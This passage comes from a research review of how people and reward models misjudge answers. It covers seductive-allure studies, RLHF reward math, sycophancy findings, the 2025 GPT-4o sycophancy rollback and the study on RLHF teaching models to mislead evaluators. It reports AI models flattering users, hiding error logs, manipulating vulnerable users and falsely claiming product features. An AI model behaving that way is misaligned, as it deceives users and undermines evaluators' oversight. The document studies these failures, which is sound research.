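A general loss of confidence can lower the false positive rate without making a judge any better. The judge in the earlier example accepted 45 of 50 right answers and 30 of 50 wrong ones after reading persuasive explanations. If self-doubt led the judge to withdraw a third of the approvals in each group, 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones would still be accepted. The false positive rate would fall from 60% to 40%, but accuracy would also fall, from 65% to 60%, and discrimination would drop from 0.30 to 0.20.

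Self-doubt could also make a judge more trusting. In earlier experiments that Meyers and colleagues describe, people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved their opinions further towards a consensus when it was attributed to economists than when it was attributed to the public. The same thing happened when they had tried to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off. Deferring to economists about economics is sensible, but a judge who feels ignorant may also defer to the explanation they are supposed to be checking if they have no other source of expertise.

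It also matters whether the judge explains before or after reading. A student pilot who tries to explain lift before opening the manual will probably fail, and will learn that they do not know how wings work. An attempt after reading will probably succeed, because the manual has supplied a chain of causes in which each step leads to the next, as Rozenblit and Keil's instructions required. To find the error, the student would have to ask what makes the two streams of air meet again behind the wing, which is not explained in the manual.

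## What technical detail, jargon and length add to an explanation's appeal

The manual also cites Bernoulli's equation, which is sound physics, and a reader may take it as support for the whole account of lift, including the false part. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake mostly by adding irrelevant scientific detail to explanations and asking people to rate them.

### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

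Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2008. Participants read about established psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. An explanation, either good or circular, followed each finding. Some explanations of each kind also mentioned the brain.

The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people "have trouble switching their point of view" to consider what someone else might know. The circular one was that "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The added neuroscience was that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. Knowing where in the brain something happens doesn't explain why it happens, so this should not have improved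 either explanation.

In the original experiment on the "seductive allure" of neuroscience, 81 laypeople, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts rated how satisfying explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but adding neuroscience made the circular ones more satisfying to laypeople and students. It did not do so for experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they included neuroscience.

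The explanations with neuroscience were also longer. In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues point out that the extra words came in the middle of the explanation and pushed the circular part into its own sentence, where it was harder to recognise as a repetition. When they moved the irrelevant neuroscience to the end, 91 students still gave higher ratings to explanations that included it, but this time the good explanations gained as well as the circular ones.

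### Separating length, brain references and jargon

Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested which part of the added text people responded to. For four of the original findings, they added empty psychological wording to the explanations that lacked neuroscience and shortened the ones that contained neuroscience, so both kinds had a long and a short version. Students and paid online workers rated them on the same scale from −3 to 3.

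| What differed | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good or circular explanation | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With or without neuroscience | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Length and neuroscience each raised ratings by about a third as much as a real improvement in the explanation did. The effects were independent, so a circular explanation that was both long and full of neuroscience would close more than half the gap with a good explanation that was short and had no neuroscience. The effect of length is less certain, because women rated long explanations higher than short ones but men rated them about equally, and Weisberg and colleagues could not explain why. Still, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites other research in which people preferred explanations that were longer, included more causes, or gave the phenomenon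 an empty label.

In another experiment, technical vocabulary made no difference. Some participants read about "brain scans" and others about "fMRI scans" and the "parietal lobe". Both kinds of explanation averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations that did not mention the brain.

Weisberg and colleagues also showed about 250 people pairs of explanations, one good and one circular, and asked them to choose the more satisfying one or call them equal. Participants chose the good one in 72% of trials when both mentioned the brain, and in 63.5% when neither did. When only the circular explanation mentioned the brain, they chose the good one in 51.7% of trials. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. Most participants who brought up the brain when asked for their reasons counted it in an explanation's favour. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking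 about brain parts and stuff".

The researchers considered this design somewhat unrealistic because people seldom have to choose between two explanations of the same thing, but raters in RLHF do so routinely. These results suggest that irrelevant detail misleads raters little when both answers contain it, and most when only the wrong answer does.

### Other sciences and a meaningless equation

The effect may extend beyond psychology. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor took explanations of findings from six sciences and added irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry for a finding in biology. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby, even if there are no females. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression.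 The bad one was that they are looking for mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The researchers could add to both explanations that aggression goes with high levels of testosterone, while keeping the length nearly the same.

The 259 participants rated explanations with technical detail 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. When the fields were analyzed separately, the added detail clearly raised ratings only in psychology. There were weaker signs of an increase in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in social science the detail lowered ratings.

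Hopkins and colleagues conclude that people generally like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think neuroscience has a special appeal. In their experiments, irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more appealing than irrelevant material from prestigious natural sciences did, perhaps because people believe the brain is the best explanation of the mind. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking were no less susceptible.

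Mathematics can have a similar effect on people who don't use it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two abstracts from published papers, one about food sharing among islanders and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, with an equation describing "sequential effects" adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation didn't refer to anything in either abstract.

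On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the research 4.7 points higher on average when its abstract included the equation. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with other degrees, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the research higher with the equation (−1.3 points). The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference between degree groups, but the experiment did not test this.

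### How large and reliable the effect is

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments involving about 13,800 participants. They found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on people's judgments, which varied considerably between experiments. The effect was stronger when the same people saw material both with and without neuroscience. Neuroscience raised people's satisfaction and sense of understanding more than it changed how convincing they found something or their verdicts as mock jurors. It did not improve their actual understanding.

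Most of the experiments described so far asked how satisfying or how good an explanation was, not how convincing it was. The difference matters for anyone who collects ratings, because judges may be less susceptible when asked whether an answer is correct than when asked which answer is better. Bennett and McLaughlin's comparison can't establish this, though, because it is between different experiments.

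Pictures of brains had little influence. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people agreed more with a news article when it came with a brain image. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Combining their results with the original ones, they estimated that the picture raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale, and the true effect could have been zero. But when they repeated the 2008 experiment on neuroscience wording five times, using only the bad explanations, they estimated that the wording raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Michael and colleagues suggest that a scan means little to people who can't connect it to anything they know, and that the article's text may already have had whatever effect neuroscience could have.

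Väth and colleagues' replication is less clear-cut. Between 2008 and 2022, they asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to each rate one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here, adding neuroscience hardly made the circular explanation more satisfying, but it made the good one less so. The difference in satisfaction fell from 0.87 to 0.21, so the students became worse at telling the two apart. These figures come from a single example, and the results varied greatly from year to year.

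In an online study by Väth and colleagues, 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, rated explanations of 18 findings. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised the ratings of people with little expertise, and this effect shrank as expertise increased. The effect did not depend on whether the explanation was good or circular. The study found no evidence that experts distinguished good explanations from circular ones better than other people did. Some experts gave two or three points to explanations that only repeated the finding.

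The evidence is mixed on whether irrelevant detail makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad ones or only makes them rate both more highly. The original experiment suggests that it makes people worse at telling them apart, because bad explanations gained the most. Väth and colleagues' online study and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment suggest that it only raises ratings. But even if it raises every explanation's rating equally, people are worse at telling good from bad when the bad explanations contain more irrelevant detail, as the side-by-side comparisons showed.

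### Why jargon can be hard to read and still satisfy

Jargon sometimes puts people off, as we would expect if people trust what they find easy to read. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) found in an experiment with 650 people that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process. Readers then resisted the message more, saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less.

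In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo tried to reconcile such results with those on irrelevant neuroscience. They noticed that in studies where jargon did harm, researchers had mostly used it to replace plain words in fairly complete explanations and asked how comprehensible the result was. In studies where it helped, researchers had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying they were. They varied these factors separately in nine experiments with 6,698 participants.

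One of their topics was why some sweets give off light when crushed. The circular explanation was that "because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". The version with jargon also mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves". A complete explanation described how crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy that the material absorbs and gives off again as light. The table shows how much jargon raised or lowered the average rating, in points.

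| Explanation | Satisfaction: jargon added | Satisfaction: jargon replaced plain words | Comprehensibility: jargon added | Comprehensibility: jargon replaced plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10* | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02* | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08* | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.)

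Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain words, it also made them harder to understand, so ease of reading can't account for the increase in satisfaction. Cruz and Lombrozo propose that laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation when the wording is plain, but assume that an unfamiliar technical term fills it. In a further experiment, participants reported fewer gaps in circular explanations with jargon, and this accounted for part of the increase in satisfaction.

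Readers also found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained made-up jargon, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". The result held when the explanations appeared as social media posts.

Jargon may also make an explanation more satisfying partly because readers take it as a sign that the writer is an expert and so trust the explanation, but this can't be the whole reason. Participants thought that writers who used jargon knew more, whether or not the explanation was complete, yet jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying.

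This account may also explain why technical vocabulary added nothing in Weisberg and colleagues' experiment. "Brain scans" and "fMRI scans" both point to a process in the brain, and either phrase may be enough to make a reader think somebody has found the mechanism. If so, the appeal would come from mentioning a mechanism the reader can't examine, however it is worded.

Cruz and Lombrozo don't think this is necessarily irrational. A layperson who reads "base excision repair mechanisms" may reasonably assume that the term stands for something biologists understand, much as Hardwig's layperson relies on an expert's reasons without knowing them. The assumption is safe only if the writer chose the term because it belongs in the explanation, and readers were also satisfied by "dryholysis", a term no biologist understands.

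The effect of jargon also depends on readers' goals. Huang and Wang (2024) tested corrections of false claims about climate change. Jargon made the corrections more effective for readers asked to concentrate on accuracy, partly because it made the message seem more credible, but less effective for readers without a particular goal. People who rate technical answers are usually told to focus on accuracy, so they may be more like the first group. However, in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025), scientists who avoided jargon seemed more honest and well-meaning, although jargon did not reduce the credibility of the source.

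Cruz and Lombrozo also had 512 people read circular explanations with and without jargon, rate them, and then write their own. Satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the explanations with jargon and rose by 0.13 for those without, which cut the advantage of jargon roughly in half. Writing an explanation therefore made people more critical only of the explanations with jargon. But all the explanations were circular, so the experiment doesn't show whether the exercise helps people tell good explanations from bad ones. The results were less encouraging in a related experiment, where participants tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanations equipped them to answer. Their satisfaction with circular explanations containing jargon fell by about 0.22 points, but it also fell by 0.13 for complete explanations.

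### Longer answers from language models

A language model can easily add technical terms and paragraphs to any answer. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that models might come to use jargon by default because people respond to it, but they did not test any models. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to the length of a model's explanations.

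The researchers gave GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects and short trivia questions. Each model first gave an answer, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible responses. The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Most had no expertise in the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, which nonexperts answer little better than by guessing.

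The researchers chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own confidence scores were, so the scores evidently contained information about reliability that did not reach the reader.

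In a second set of experiments, 179 people read explanations of three lengths, opening with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models are now several generations old, but this result is more about readers than about the models. The result also fits Weisberg and colleagues' finding that padding makes explanations of psychology more satisfying.

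Steyvers and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the wording of explanations. When an explanation expressed doubt where the model's confidence was low and certainty where it was high, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy and its explanations express that confidence honestly.

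## How training on human approval rewards convincing errors

If raters trust longer explanations more, a model trained on their ratings can earn a higher reward by writing more instead of getting more answers right. Whether this makes the model less accurate depends partly on the raters and partly on how often its polished answers were wrong before training.

### How a reward model learns to value polish

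Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time.

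In an invented example, answers differ only in whether they are right and whether they are polished. When two answers are equally polished, raters choose the right one 65% of the time. When two answers are equally correct, they choose the polished one 88% of the time. The scores that fit these choices are

$$r(y)=0.6\times\text{correct}+2\times\text{polished}$$

where each feature counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it does not. The reward model has learned to value correctness, but a wrong, polished answer scores 2 and a right, plain one only 0.6, so the wrong one wins 80% of the time. More comparisons from the same raters would not help, because they would only pin down the same two weights more precisely.

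### How the reward changes the model

Developers then train the language model to score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this training. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

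$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is right half the time. Suppose also that its right answers are mostly plain and its wrong ones mostly polished.

| Answer | Before training | Multiplied by | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 40% | 1.8 | 14% |
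| Right, polished | 10% | 13.5 | 26% |
| Wrong, plain | 10% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Wrong, polished | 40% | 7.4 | 58% |

Polished answers rise from 50% to 84% of the total, and overall accuracy falls from 50% to 40%, even though the reward favours correctness. Accuracy improves among both plain answers (from 80% to 88%) and polished ones (from 20% to 31%). It falls overall because polished answers, which are still mostly wrong, make up a larger share of the total.

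The same reward doesn't do this harm if polish and error are unrelated. If all four kinds of answer start at 25%, accuracy rises to about 65%, the same as with a reward for correctness alone. Rewarding polish can even help when right answers are more likely to be polished. In the earlier example, 80% of right explanations and 40% of wrong ones read well, and a model that started with those proportions would end up 76% accurate.

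Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a type of answer more common if, in the starting model, answers of that type have a higher average multiplier than the rest. In the table, the average multiplier is 6.1 for wrong answers and 4.2 for right ones. When training is light, comparing average rewards is enough, and these are 1.6 for wrong answers and 1.0 for right ones. Developers could therefore look for the problem before training by scoring a sample of right and wrong answers from the starting model.

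Training harder on approval can eventually raise accuracy again, because answers that are both right and polished earn the highest reward. In the example, accuracy recovers to 47% if the penalty is half as strong and to 60% if it is a third as strong. But this depends on the model already giving some right, polished answers, and it may seldom do so on questions that are hard for it.

### Judges who see only part of the evidence

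The raters in this example see the whole answer and are too impressed by its style. Raters can also misjudge an answer when they can't see all the evidence. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI assistant that tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the user will not look. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding the error message.

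Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees an observation $o$, such as the log, and has a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about how likely each possible course of events $s$ is. If $G(s)$ is the true value of those events, the rater judges the observation by its expected value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they were based on $G$, so it trains the model to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, a trained model that falls short of the best possible model must show at least one of two problems. In *deceptive inflation*, raters overestimate the trained model's work by more than they would overestimate the best model's. In *overjustification*, the trained model sacrifices real value to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail.

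When a judge marks each answer either right or wrong, deceptive inflation means more false positives. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the judge's average overestimate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong but accepted.

If raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly from that, they would know how little they could conclude from a clean log, and the mismatch would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They show that developers can sometimes correct for what raters believe, but in other cases the raters' choices do not contain enough information to determine what they value.

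The raters in this theory have expertise but lack information. A nonexpert who reads every line of a technical argument is in a similar position, because a step they cannot check may be little more informative to them than a hidden step.

### What paid annotators reward

Developers collect approval ratings from paid annotators, who judge answers according to instructions, and from users, who rate answers to their own questions. Most of the early evidence on biased ratings comes from paid annotators.

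In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had some crowdworkers score models' answers from 1 to 5 and others mark specific errors in them. Refusals lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The researchers then told models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, and checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, especially in authoritative answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers.

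Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68, perhaps partly because good answers tend to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call the evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary, because the models also differed in other ways.

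Agreeing with the user can also win approval. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train models to be helpful. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices. Annotators favoured truthful answers, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs.

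No feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That corresponds to a weight of about 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry formula, compared with 2 for polish in the invented example. But training divides the weight by $\beta$, the penalty for drifting, so even a weak preference can change a model's behaviour considerably if $\beta$ is small.

Sharma and colleagues also compared three kinds of answer to 266 misconceptions: persuasive answers that agreed with the user's mistake, answers that only corrected it, and answers that corrected and explained it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything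 up also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Even so, optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning progressed, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began.

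### Biases that persist in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the right answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. This is a problem for the proposal that models should express doubt when their confidence is low, because training with these reward models would discourage them from doing so.

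The researchers also tested how a user's mistaken opinion affects reward models. They used only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time.

Attempts to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can overcorrect. People who compare answers tend to choose longer ones, so reward models trained on their choices can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The oldest model that Fein and colleagues tested did this on school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias, instead penalised long answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

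Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and answer order by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations. This did not work for sycophancy. Any change that made the reward model agree less with mistaken users also did some harm, such as making it agree less with users who were right. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that correcting one bias can redirect the optimisation towards others. For instance, a reward model that no longer favours length may still favour confident wording.

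Shapira and colleagues tested whether such biases change which answers a model gives. They used questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's first one, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others, as their theory predicted.

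### What users reward

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much style affected these votes by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma\cdot z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ lists the differences in style between their answers, and $\gamma$ contains the weights of those differences. The style features were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. After this adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. But Li and colleagues note that an answer may be long because it includes useful reasoning,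 in which case the adjustment removes some substance along with the style. LMArena's follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the style features.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of users and paid annotators. They measured how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, then subtracted how often it agreed less.

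| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Both answers agreed with the user equally in most comparisons in two of the datasets, and in about 40% in the third. The overall preference for agreement was modest, and partly deserved because the user was sometimes right. Users' votes favoured agreement most strongly when people made invalid claims about morality or relationships, whereas the annotators in five countries slightly preferred answers that agreed less. The questions and instructions also differed, so this does not prove that users are more easily flattered than annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved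 approval can distort a reward model if the model learns to favour agreement in general.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. A user who holds a misconception may prefer an answer that repeats it, while an independent annotator may not share the misconception. Good writing can still mislead independent annotators, as it sometimes did in Sharma and colleagues' test.

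An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, showed what can happen when users' ratings influence a widely used product. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as trying to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

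The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated their effects, so the incident does not prove that the ratings alone were responsible.

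OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the training. The update did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

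Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

### How much sycophancy comes from preference training

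If human approval were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this by running three sycophancy tests on each of three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

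The models were already sycophantic before preference training. In the previous stage, developers train a model to imitate examples of good responses, and by the end of it every score was at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. On a test of how models respond to people asking for advice, the three scores rose from 41–53% to 75–84% during that stage.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in these models. They fit Shapira and colleagues' theory better, because in that theory training on a reward can only amplify or suppress what a model already does. The results may not apply to larger models, or to products like ChatGPT that also learn from users' ratings. Yang and colleagues measured agreement and flattery, not whether wrong explanations had become more convincing.

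### Rating answers after the consequences are known

A shopper who wants an 8K television may be pleased when a chatbot says that a cheap set has that resolution, then disappointed when the set arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting ratings after the outcome is known. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets their needs, and the rater sees this before rating the chatbot. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so raising false hopes no longer earns a better rating.

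The researchers trained one version of a shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with hindsight. A language model played the customers and supplied both sets of ratings. Then 200 people each used one version to choose products whose features they could not see. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
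|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants at first, so their immediate ratings could not have revealed which one was misleading them.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what an assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed about products. When it had no information about a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, it still claimed the feature was there 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%. When the feature was present, the rate rose only from 87.5% to 97.8%, so the assistant's claims became a much poorer guide to whether a product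 had a feature. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that it had stopped reporting the facts faithfully, rather than become confused about them.

These experiments come closer than the sycophancy studies to showing that training produces convincing falsehoods. But the training feedback was simulated, and the customers could not see the facts that would have exposed a false claim. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes it harder for human evaluators to detect wrong answers that they can examine themselves.

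Hindsight also helps only when a false explanation has consequences the rater can notice. A customer soon finds out that a television is not 8K, but a pilot who believes that air must take the same time to pass above and below a wing can fly for years without discovering the mistake.

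## The experiment on RLHF and misled evaluators, and the failed replication

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge answers and programs from two small language models before and after RLHF. After training, people accepted wrong answers and faulty programs more often, although the models had not become better at answering questions or programming. The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. At ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported flaws in the training code that could explain much of the result, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

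### Two tasks and three training rewards

In most earlier experiments on misleading models, researchers induced the behaviour deliberately, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or training it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models would mislead people when nobody intended it. They distinguish between an output's correctness, people's approval of it, and the reward that an automatic stand-in for people gives it during training. If the stand-in has the same weaknesses as people, training should raise approval even when correctness does not improve.

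One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a story or article of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). The researchers kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, had to choose between them and argue for its choice. The other task was programming. DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the dataset, about 34 per problem.

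Both models first learned to imitate examples, using 531 answers with arguments for the reading task and 2,148 reference solutions for the programming task. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards.

- For reading comprehension, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments, which came from an earlier study of debate.
- In a separate run on the same task, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.
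- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming reward imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts (0.63). Full correctness predicted the verdicts less well (0.49).

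### What people accepted before and after training

Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the reading answers. They saw the question, the story, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about a fifth of the story in that time. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

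The researchers screened both groups. They hired 45 readers and dropped ten after a practice round, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They rated how likely each output was to be correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The study used 250 questions for each task.

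| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |
| Share of verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness, in points | little change | −1.8 | little change |

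The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Since each reading question had two options, the model picked the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument for that answer changed. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so differences of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures also reveal which outputs gained approval. Since every mistaken verdict is either a false positive or a false negative,

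$$\text{share wrong but accepted}=\frac{\text{approval}+\text{mistaken verdicts}-\text{correctness}}{2}$$

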